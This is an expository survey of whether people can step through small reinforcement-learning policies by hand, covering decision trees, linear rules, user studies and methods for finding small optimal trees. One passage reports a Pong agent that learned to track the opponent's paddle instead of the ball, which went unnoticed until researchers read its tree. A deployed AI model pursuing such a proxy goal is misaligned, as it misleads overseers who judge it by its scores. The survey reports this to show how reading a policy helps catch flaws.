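# Model size and human simulatability in learned policies

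## Policies, their size and what it means to simulate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and is trained to collect more reward. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose constants, called *parameters* or weights, are set by training. Even for toy problems, the network usually has thousands of parameters, too many for anyone to work through the calculation by hand. Sometimes a far smaller rule works as well, and a person can follow every step of it. But small rules are often hard to learn, and for some tasks a good one may not exist.

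### A cart and a pole

The standard teaching example is cart-pole, which goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, a pole stands on an unpowered hinge on top of a cart, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It has no other actions. What it observes, the *state*, is four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from vertical and the pole's angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The total reward in an episode is the *return*, so a perfect policy has a return of 500. (An older version stops at 200 steps, which matters when comparing papers.)

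An agent can learn this by trial. It starts with more or less random pushes, and training makes a push more likely if things went better than expected afterwards. That requires an expectation, and many methods learn one with a second model. The *actor* is the policy itself, which chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, a quantity written $V(s)$. After one step, training compares the critic's estimate with what happened:

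$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically 0.99, that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a push earns a reward of 1 and the critic's estimate falls from 50 to 40. Then $\delta = 1 + 0.99 \times 40 - 50 = -9.4$. The negative value means the push turned out worse than estimated, so training makes it less likely in that state.

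The critic is used only during training, so its size does not affect how readable the final policy is. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) therefore replace the actor with a small decision tree but keep the critic as a neural network.

Instead of learning by trial, a policy can copy an expert, which may be a person or a large trained network. In *behavioural cloning*, the expert controls the cart while a computer records each state and the action the expert took. Supervised learning then fits a policy to those pairs, much as it would fit a spam filter to labelled emails. However, the copy makes mistakes, which take it into states that the expert never visited. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that deals with this problem by letting the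 copy act, collecting the expert's choice for every state the copy reaches, and training again on the enlarged record.

### A formula, a tree and a network

A *linear policy* multiplies each observed number by a weight, adds up the results and acts on the total. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a hand-written one for cart-pole that pushes right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity. A policy trained in the paper came out close to the same rule. The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Basic Usage* gives a sample starting state with an angle of about 0.0235 and an angular velocity of about 0.0146. Three times 0.0235 plus 0.0146 is roughly 0.085, which is positive, so the policy pushes right. With more than two actions, a linear policy computes one score per action and takes the highest. MountainCar,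 a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, has two observed numbers and three actions, so a linear policy for it needs nine numbers, six weights and three constants.

A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single observed number, until it reaches a leaf that gives the action. Its *depth* is the largest number of tests on any route to a leaf. Rule lists are closely related to decision trees. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses evolutionary search to find a very short rule list for cart-pole: if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, push right; otherwise push left. Written as a tree, it has depth two. The sample state passes both tests, so the rule again pushes the cart right. *BASIL* reports the maximum return of 500 for this rule.

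A *neural network* consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A network with two neurons can behave exactly like the linear formula. One neuron outputs $3\theta + \dot\theta$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, the other outputs $-(3\theta + \dot\theta)$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the policy pushes toward the side whose neuron has the larger output. Researchers use much larger networks. Vos and Verwer's comparison network has two layers of 64 neurons, which gives 4,610 parameters for cart-pole, and the one Shahnazari and colleagues trained has over 30,000.

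The most compact form depends on the task. *EVOTER* (2022) gives a cart-pole rule that compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. On a graph of those two variables, the boundary between "left" and "right" is a slanted line. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate that line with steps, and a tree with four levels still fits it poorly. A tree is better suited to a rule like "push left inside this band, right outside it", which takes two tests and can't be expressed by a single linear threshold.

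### What a person has to do

The usual definition of simulatability comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton was writing about supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside, but the definition carries over easily because a policy's output is an action. The field still uses this definition. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output.

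Lipton separated the work of computing a single action from the total size of the policy, which a person has to read to know how it behaves in every situation. For a linear formula or a standard neural network, the two are nearly the same, because every weight is used to compute every action. In contrast, a tree of depth $d$ needs at most $d$ tests to reach an action but can contain up to $2^d - 1$ tests, so each extra level adds one step to the calculation and can roughly double the number of tests to read.

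Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 for the Atari game Pong. The smallest one with a perfect score had 769 nodes, made up of 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can find its move in one situation with at most 16 comparisons, which takes about a minute, but has to go through all 385 leaves to find out whether it *ever* moves away from the ball.

| Policy | Work for one action | What there is to read |
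|---|---|---|
| Linear cart-pole rule quoted by Ding and colleagues | One multiplication, one addition, one comparison | One formula |
| Cart-pole rule from Shahnazari and colleagues | At most two comparisons | Two thresholds |
| Pong tree from Bastani and colleagues | At most 16 comparisons | 384 tests, 385 leaves |
| Cart-pole network in Vos and Verwer | 4,480 multiplications, plus 128 evaluations of a curve | 4,610 parameters |

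Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits are tight enough to confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. No type of model is therefore readable by nature, and a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The people who build small policies seem to reach the limit early. Vos and Verwer trained a tree of 29 nodes for a harder cart-pole task, in which the pole starts out hanging down, and wrote that it "might be too large to completely interpret". They explained the branches for a cart near either edge of the track, which mirror each other, but not the middle branch. Experiments on human subjects are a better guide than two researchers' experience with their own tree, but their difficulty with 29 nodes suggests that 769 would be much harder to interpret.

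Counting nodes or rules can also make a policy seem harder to simulate than it is. The rule list that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved for MountainCar has five rules with seven tests in total. The fifth rule can never apply, because the third covers every remaining state with a position above 0.30 and the fourth then covers every position below 0.60. For any position below 0.60 and velocity above −0.07, the whole list reduces to a single test of whether the car is moving right. If it is, the policy pushes right; otherwise, it pushes left. Readers have to work through the rules to discover this simplification.

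Measures of size leave out two more things that affect whether a person can simulate a policy. First, the inputs have to mean something to the reader. Vos and Verwer chose tasks with informative features and avoided image-based ones, where each input is a single pixel and a reader learns almost nothing from a test on it. Second, working out one action is not enough to predict behaviour. A cart-pole episode has up to 500 actions, and each one changes the state that the next one depends on, so a person needs the physics as well as the policy to foresee where the cart ends up.

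### Why anyone would want this

A policy that scores well may still be worth reading. Lipton argues that people demand interpretability when the formal training objective doesn't match what matters in deployment. In reinforcement learning, that objective is the return, and a high return in testing can hide many flaws in a policy.

Checking a controller before deployment is the more obvious use. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the paddle must never miss it. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then gave the tree and the game's equations of motion to Z3, an automatic solver, which found that the paddle can oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. They examined the case by hand, located a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to override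 it. The solver then proved that the repaired policy never loses. For a cart-pole tree, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Because software found the Pong fault, this is only partial evidence for the value of human reading, but the tree's small size made the proof feasible and let people see what to repair.

The other use is catching a policy that has learned the wrong goal. The best-known case is also from Pong, in the full Atari version with an opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave their agents named objects and the relations between them, such as distances, instead of raw pixels. They trained a small neural network on these inputs and used VIPER to copy it into a decision tree. When they traced the tree's decision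 in one game state, they found that it tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%, and an agent that follows the paddle looks the same as one that plays Pong as intended.

To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. The tree agents dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the standard game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. An agent retrained without the opponent in its inputs could play both versions.

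Anyone can hide the opponent from a black-box policy and test it without reading it. But someone has to think of that test first, and the flaw was previously unknown, even though the game is one of the most familiar in the field. Little reading was necessary. One route through the tree was enough, because the work per action was small and the inputs had names. Proving that the agent *never* relies on the opponent would have taken much more work.

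### Three separate questions

When a small policy performs badly, it may be too small for the task, or training may have failed to find parameters that would work. A behaviour is *representable* by a model if some setting of the model's parameters would produce it, even if no one ever finds that setting. A model is *trainable* if the training method in use reliably brings it to good behaviour.

Even when a small model can represent a good policy, whether training finds it depends on the method. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues found that a three-node tree, with one test and two leaves, achieves a perfect 200 on their version of the task. Yet when they trained trees directly with fitted Q iteration, the return had reached only 104 after 200,000 practice episodes. A different method might do better, since Vos and Verwer later trained trees of at most 16 leaves directly on the 500-step version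 and averaged about 494.

A small policy can therefore be disappointing for three reasons, which call for different remedies. It may be too small to represent good behaviour. It may be large enough, but training may fail to find that behaviour. Or training may find it, but a person may be unable to follow the resulting policy.

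## How much of a policy a person can simulate

A person who tries to follow a policy by hand can run out of time, lose track or make arithmetic mistakes. Lipton argued that these limits are tight but did not measure them. Several research groups have since given people a model and an input and tested whether they could work out the output.

### Working out one output

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test. The researchers asked 1,000 people online to calculate the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression is a weighted sum with a threshold, so for this purpose it works like a linear policy with two actions. Worksheets led people through every multiplication and addition, and they could use calculators. Each answer was yes or no, so guessing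 would be right half the time. People then saw the same model with one input slightly changed and had to give the new output, without blanks for redoing the calculation. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had fully tried.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
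| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These percentages overstate how many people could simulate the models, because half of all guesses are right. If everyone either did the calculation correctly or guessed, about 54% of people correctly simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. This assumption is crude, since someone who makes a small mistake can still end up on the right side of the threshold. But the estimate suggests that most people could not reliably calculate a weighted sum of at most five inputs, even with instructions.

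The networks that Slack and colleagues tested had at most 34 parameters. They describe one hidden layer of three neurons, though the worksheet they reproduce has two such layers. Some participants still spent more than 30 minutes on a single network. When the input was changed, participants' answers for the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

To compare different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output. Each level of a tree takes three operations, which fetch a value, compare it and check whether the route has ended. In their example, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations and an answer ten levels down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model. People consistently failed on the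 largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations. The evidence for that threshold is weak because only networks were that large in the study, so people may have struggled with networks rather than with the number of operations.

Those models were classifiers trained on synthetic data, but trees also do better when people trace learned policies. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out what a tree, a rule list and a neural network would do in five cart-pole states. The researchers had simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its curved functions, but people were still faster with the tree and the list and rated them more usable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned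 the task. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja, Chen and colleagues had 34 people compare a neural network with a tree that has a short linear formula at each leaf. People rated the tree easier to simulate and quicker to validate. Both samples are small, and the ratings measure people's opinions rather than their accuracy.

It also matters who is reading. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or a text description. Trees and programs gave better predictions overall. Among people with little computing experience, however, the text gave better predictions than either. A tree that its developer can simulate may therefore be the wrong format for the person who has to work beside the robot. (Experiments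 like these are expensive, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes automatic stand-ins that lead to similar conclusions.)

People can pass a test of simulatability without understanding what the policy is doing. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to find a decision tree's action in four states of the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen. A typical check in the tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Someone can trace three such checks correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pacman is running away from a ghost.

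Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but they gave people no other kind of model for comparison. The tree people traced also differs from the policy that scored well. The four questions supply values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in a tree from an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). The corresponding tree in *ReShap* starts by testing feature 13. The trees printed in *ReShap* also stop at depth three for legibility, while the reported returns come from the full trees. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people could follow the policy that earned those returns.

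### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

People often read a policy to catch its faults, as with the Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people who can simulate a model are good at noticing when it goes wrong.

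The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The conditions differed only in whether the formula used two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and in whether its weights were visible. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas gave the same rounded prediction, apart from one unusual apartment described below.

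In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those who had a model then guessed what it would predict for new ones. One group could see a formula that used only two facts about each apartment, adding \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot. This formula is easy to remember, and the group's guesses were the closest by a clear margin. The group that could see all eight weights did worse than even the people who saw no weights. Those people had only past examples to go on, which apparently helped them more than a formula with eight terms would have. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

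The test ended with two odd one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and one with three. The formula gave so much weight to bathrooms that it priced both far too high. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, so seeing how the formula worked made them *less* likely to correct it. For the less extreme two-bathroom apartment, there was no significant difference between the groups. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern.

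Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. Their later results fit this explanation. When people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they didn't get the message, but made no significant difference if they did.

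Reading a model can still reveal where it goes wrong. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue an extra bathroom, much as Delfosse and colleagues did with the Pong tree. An analyst with time to study a model can look for cases where it would fail, while someone handling one case after another has to notice when a case is strange. A small policy seems to help the analyst more. The experiments tested only laypeople on one task with linear formulas, so the results might differ for trees or trained operators.

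### The human window

Long before these experiments, Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982) used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow. The idea came out of work on chess endgames, and van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains it with the ending of king and queen against king and rook.

Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs had computed the best move for every position in this ending and stored the results in a table of about 4 million entries. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters can ordinarily do it against any human. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters played the queen's side against Thompson's table and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but the table contained only positions and moves.

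A person can use such a table, since finding a move takes only one look-up. But nobody could remember it, and reading it through at one entry per second would take about 1,100 hours. A program at the other extreme contains only the rules of chess and searches through every continuation. It is short enough for a person to read and check, but nobody can carry out the search more than a few moves deep. Michie's window lies between these extremes, where a person can both understand the program and execute it. Van Emden and Vellino describe programs for this ending that might fit. Some have rules that match a class of positions to a move. Others have rules that match a class of positions to an easier goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and then search only far enough to reach that goal.

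Learned policies can also fall outside the window of what a person can simulate, by requiring too much memory or too much calculation. A deep decision tree, such as the 769-node one for Pong, is easy to use for one action but too long to remember, like Thompson's table. An ordinary neural network requires too much of both, which makes it harder to simulate than either chess program.

Michie cared about this because people have to supervise machines. One of his examples was a Dutch steel mill that the Hoogovens company put under computer control in the 1970s. Human operators could override the computer, but they couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing, so they intervened when the computer was right. Later, after they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when it was wrong. This is a single case, and a more readable program might not have fixed the problem. Still, it resembles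 the apartment experiments, in which people could also correct a model but did not know when to.

### The arithmetic for a simulated robot

Cart-pole has only four inputs. HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated robots that researchers often use as tests, each have 17 inputs and 6 outputs, one for each motor. Consider a network with two hidden layers of $h$ neurons. The first layer has $17h$ weights and $h$ constants, the second has $h^2$ weights and $h$ constants, and the output layer has $6h$ weights and 6 constants:

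$$(17h + h) + (h^2 + h) + (6h + 6) = h^2 + 25h + 6$$

A linear policy for the same robot has $17 \times 6 = 102$ weights and 6 constants, or 108 parameters. A decision tree of depth four has at most 15 tests and uses at most four of them to choose an action.

To turn these counts into time, we assume that a person with a calculator needs ten seconds per parameter, enough to multiply a weight by its input and add the result to a running total. We also assume ten seconds for each test in the tree and ignore the time needed to apply the curves.

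| Policy | Size | Time to work out one action |
|---|---|---|
| Network, $h = 256$ | 71,942 parameters | 200 hours |
| Network, $h = 32$ | 1,830 parameters | 5 hours |
| Network, $h = 8$ | 270 parameters | 45 minutes |
| Linear policy | 108 parameters | 18 minutes |
| Tree of depth four | 15 tests, four used | 40 seconds |

A width of 256 is common for such robots, and at that width a person would need five working weeks of arithmetic to compute one action. Reducing the width from 256 to 32 cuts the work by a factor of 39, because the $h^2$ term shrinks quickly. Reducing it from 32 to 8 cuts the work by a factor of only about 7. At $h = 8$, most of the parameters connect the hidden neurons to the inputs and outputs, and the weights on the 17 inputs alone make up half the network. Dropping some inputs would therefore help at least as much as narrowing the layers further.

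Ten seconds is probably optimistic. The slowest people in the study by Slack and colleagues spent over 30 minutes on networks with at most 34 parameters, or more than 50 seconds per parameter. At that pace, the network with $h = 8$ would take about four hours.

Mistakes are a problem too. If a person makes one mistake in every thousand steps on average, the chance of a perfect calculation is about 90% for the linear policy, 76% for the network with $h = 8$, 16% for the one with $h = 32$, and effectively zero for the largest network. A mistake may change a motor command only slightly, but the person has no easy way to tell whether it has done more than that.

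The tree looks far better than everything else in the table, partly because it does less. Each of its 16 leaves holds six fixed motor commands, which adds 96 numbers to read and limits the robot to 16 combinations of commands. It is far from clear that 16 combinations are enough to walk well. Replacing the fixed commands with linear formulas would make the tree more flexible, but a full formula at every leaf would add 18 minutes to simulating each action and bring the total to 1,728 parameters.

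### From one action to a whole episode

Most of these tasks require a single output, whereas a controller acts hundreds of times. Episodes for these robots usually last 1,000 steps. At the same pace, a person would need 11 hours to work through one episode for the depth-four tree, 300 hours for the linear policy and 750 hours for the network with $h = 8$. The network with $h = 256$ would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. These times exclude the physics needed to work out each new state.

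Testing a person on separate states also doesn't show how mistakes affect predictions of a whole run. Someone who predicts 99% of actions correctly, with independent errors, has less than a 1% chance of getting 500 in a row right. After a wrong prediction, the person continues from a state that the real robot never reached. Behavioural cloning has the same problem. Some mistakes are harmless, though. A good cart-pole policy corrects a wrong push within a few steps, so a person could get several actions wrong and still correctly predict that the pole stays up.

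For both reasons, the share of actions that someone predicts correctly is a poor guide to whether they can foresee the outcome. Something similar happens when one program imitates another. In a lunar landing task, Qian and colleagues trained two simple models to copy the same network. A decision tree chose the network's action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. A logistic regression agreed less often, in 73% of states, but earned 198%. The copies' returns depended on where they disagreed with the network, and presumably a person's ability to foresee the outcome also depends on where their predictions are wrong.

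In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. The agents had been trained to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. People who were told the agent's next action picked the right goal 28.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and they were right less often when they felt more confident. A video of the agent acting in a similar situation raised accuracy to 53%. The people told the next action did not see the rule that produced it, so the experiment is not a fair test of a readable policy. It does suggest that someone can know what an agent will do next and still have almost no idea what its goal is.

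People can learn to predict longer stretches of behaviour, at least in small worlds. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed people how a robot moved around grids of 12 or 30 squares and asked them to predict its whole path on new grids. The people who did best inferred from the examples what the robot was rewarded for, then planned a path as the robot would. But Narayan notes that earlier attempts to teach subtle policies by demonstration seem to reach a limit, even with several kinds of extra help.

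If people predict behaviour by working out what a policy is for, a small policy can help them in ways that an operation count does not measure. Someone who reads the cart-pole rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ can see that it pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling, and can reasonably expect the pole to stay up without calculating any of the 500 actions. But the rule does not use the cart's position, so predicting whether the cart will drift off the end of the track still requires working through the physics.

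## What a small policy can represent

Removing training from the comparison helps to show what small policies can represent. This is possible when a task has a complete model, called a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions available in each one and the probability of every outcome. A program can use this model to calculate the best possible return without any trial and error. If the best policy of a given size falls short of that return, the size limit caused the shortfall, because training played no part in it.

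### A slippery maze

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a robot in a small maze. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. It can move up, down, left or right, but 10% of the time it slips into a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. The policy is a decision tree, and each test compares one of the robot's two coordinates with a constant.

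Storm, a program that analyses such models, calculates that the best policy needs 12.8 steps on average. Only one policy achieves this, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth four. The best tree of depth two needs 13.3 steps, about 4% more, but it has at most three tests, so a person could memorise it. A tree of depth four can have up to 15 tests.

The small tree uses fewer tests because it doesn't encode good directions for every part of the maze. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped passage in the upper left corner, but gives poor directions to a robot that ends up there anyway. In one square, it sends the robot right, into a wall, so the robot mostly stays put until it happens to slip upwards. This wastes many steps, but the average barely changes because the robot is rarely there. A policy can therefore be wrong in many states with little effect on its average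 performance. It can also contain instructions that look absurd to a reader who doesn't know why they are harmless.

### Compressing one policy or searching among small ones

There are two ways to get a small tree for a task like this. One is to calculate an optimal policy and then look for the smallest tree that reproduces it. The other is to fix the size first and search for the best policy among all trees of that size. In the maze, only the second method can find the depth-two tree, because the first has to reproduce the optimal action in the staircase too and so can't produce a tree shallower than depth four.

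Searching for a small policy can help even when no loss of return is acceptable, because many tasks have several optimal policies and a program like Storm returns whichever one it reaches first. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth two for tasks where Storm's optimal policy did not fit in a tree of depth five.

Checking every tree is out of the question for all but the smallest tasks, so their method, called DTPAYNT, rules out large groups of trees at once. It starts with the group of all trees of a given shape and works as follows:

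1. For each state, list the actions that at least one tree in the group would take. Then calculate the best policy that uses only those actions, ignoring whether any single tree could make all of these choices together. No tree in the group can do better than this policy.
2. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole group.
3. Otherwise, ask the solver Z3 whether some tree in the group represents the policy exactly. If one does, it is the best tree in the group, so record it and move on.
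4. If none does, split the group in two and repeat the process on each half.

In the maze, the first split might separate trees that send the robot up at the start from trees that send it right. To choose a useful split, the method searches for two trees that differ in a single number or action and that between them reproduce the policy in the states that caused the conflict. It puts those two trees in different halves.

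With unlimited time, this procedure is certain to find the best tree. But the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly, and most runs reached the 20-minute limit before they had covered every tree. Finding a good tree therefore proves that a small policy can perform the task well, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

The table compares DTPAYNT with dtControl, a fast tool that compresses a given optimal policy without guaranteeing the smallest tree. The values are scaled so that 0 is the result of acting at random and 1 is the optimum.

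| Task | Tests after compressing an optimal policy | Tests after searching | Value after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | About 380 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Consensus protocol, larger version | 841 | 452 | 0.99 |
| Network-sharing protocol (CSMA), 1.5 million states | 236 | 22 | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man, 853,000 states | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |
| FireWire protocol, 212,000 states | 12 | 14 | 1 |

For the CSMA model and the larger consensus model, searching from scratch failed to find a good small tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead started from the compressed tree and used DTPAYNT to replace one branch at a time with a smaller one, accepting a loss of up to 1%. This reduced the depth of the CSMA tree from 19 to 6, but the larger consensus tree still had 452 tests and a depth of 16, far too much to read. On three other tasks, good trees seem to need a depth of more than eight. The number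 of states is a poor guide to how large a policy has to be, since a model with 1.5 million states needed only 22 tests while one with 23,000 states kept 452.

Some of these trees are also small because they rely on a default rule. If a tree outputs an action that isn't available in the current state, the policy picks an available one at random. Under this rule, the tree for one model with a million states needs no tests, because outputting the same action in every state is optimal. A person simulating such a policy also has to know which actions are available, which the tree doesn't show.

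*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) also searches for the best tree of a fixed size, but improves one tree step by step. It calculates how much reward the current tree earns from each state, finds the tree that would be best if those estimates were correct, and repeats. This is easier to compute, but the guarantee is weaker. The method is certain to reach the optimum only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy. No tree of depth two can do so in the slippery maze.

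Xiong and colleagues tested trees of depth three on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states. They compared SPOT with OMDT, an earlier method by Vos and Verwer that writes the task and the tree into one large optimisation problem. The results were mixed. On a FireWire model, SPOT raised the normalised return from 0.05 to 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Without that start, it scored about zero. On one CSMA model, the return rose by 506%, but only from 0.0005 to 0.0029. Andriushchenko and colleagues report trees within 1% of the optimum for a model of the same protocol, but they allowed depths of up to eight. SPOT's low scores could come from the depth limit or from the search, and nobody has compared SPOT directly with Andriushchenko and colleagues' method.

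### Which tests a tree may use

One of the tasks in *SPOT* has a tiger chasing an antelope on a grid of five by five squares. There are 625 states, one for each combination of the animals' coordinates, and the tiger has five actions. That allows $5^{625}$ policies, or about $10^{437}$. A tree of depth three has seven tests, each with 16 useful settings (four coordinates and four thresholds), and eight leaves with five possible actions. There are therefore at most

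$$16^7 \times 5^8 \approx 10^{14}$$

such trees. They can represent only a vanishing fraction of all policies, and yet the best tree that Xiong and colleagues found has a normalised return of 0.84.

Xiong and colleagues explain the tree's eight rules in terms of strategy. For example, they say that in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below the antelope and down when it is above. But the test behind this rule is whether the tiger's height is at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the antelope's height. The strategy they describe requires comparing the two heights, which a tree of depth three with one-variable tests can't do exactly.

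Suppose a tree has to decide whether the tiger is at least as high as the antelope. Each leaf covers a range of tiger rows combined with a range of antelope rows. If a leaf covered the case where both animals are in row 1 and the case where both are in row 3, it would also cover the case where the tiger is in row 1 and the antelope is in row 3, and the answer there is different. So the five cases where the animals share a row need five separate leaves. By the same argument, the four cases where the antelope is exactly one row higher need four more. The tree therefore needs at least nine leaves, but a tree of depth three has at most eight. If a test could use a weighted sum, one test would be enough, because it could check whether the tiger's height minus the antelope's is negative.

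The problem gets worse with finer measurements. Suppose two inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the right action depends on which is larger. The boundary between the actions is a diagonal line, much like the slanted one in cart-pole. A weighted sum makes no errors here, but a staircase with $K$ equal steps gives the wrong action in at least $1/(4K)$ of cases. Getting the error down to 1% therefore takes 25 steps and about 50 leaves.

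Useful tests don't have to be weighted sums. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Orchard, a children's board game. Four trees hold four pieces of fruit each, and the players have to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Each roll of the die shows one kind of fruit, the raven or a basket. The players' only decision comes when they roll the basket, which lets them pick any fruit. The game has about 22,500 states, and with optimal play the players win 63% of the time.

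The obvious strategy is to pick the fruit with the most pieces left, since the fullest fruit tree is the most likely to delay the end of the game. But the decision tree that Volk and colleagues made from Storm's optimal policy had 15 layers, for two reasons. First, each test could only compare the number of pieces of one fruit with a constant, so the decision tree could not directly check which fruit was most plentiful. Second, the policy contained arbitrary choices. At the start of the game all four fruits are equally good, but Storm's policy has to name one, and a decision tree that copies the policy has to reproduce that choice and every similar one.

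Volk and colleagues report that fixing only one of these problems isn't enough. They added tests for whether each fruit is the most plentiful and searched for a new policy instead of copying the old one. Within a minute, the search found a small decision tree that checks the fruits in order and picks the first one that is more plentiful than the others. Each new test involves several comparisons, so counting operations would make it look complex, but a player can see at a glance which fruit tree is fullest. The researchers had to come up with these tests themselves, which was easy only because they already understood the game.

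### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. This would lead to worse decisions if interpretable models performed worse. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that interpretable policies need not perform worse on one family of tasks. They concede that nobody has found interpretable policies for Go, chess or protein folding, but point out that such policies may still exist.

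Their mazes are grids with any number of dimensions $d$ and $k$ box-shaped obstacles whose sides line up with the axes. The agent moves one square at a time and has to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. They prove that some optimal policy is a decision tree with a depth of

$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

if each test may use a weighted sum of the coordinates. The $O$ means that the depth grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. In two dimensions, $2^d$ is just 4, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

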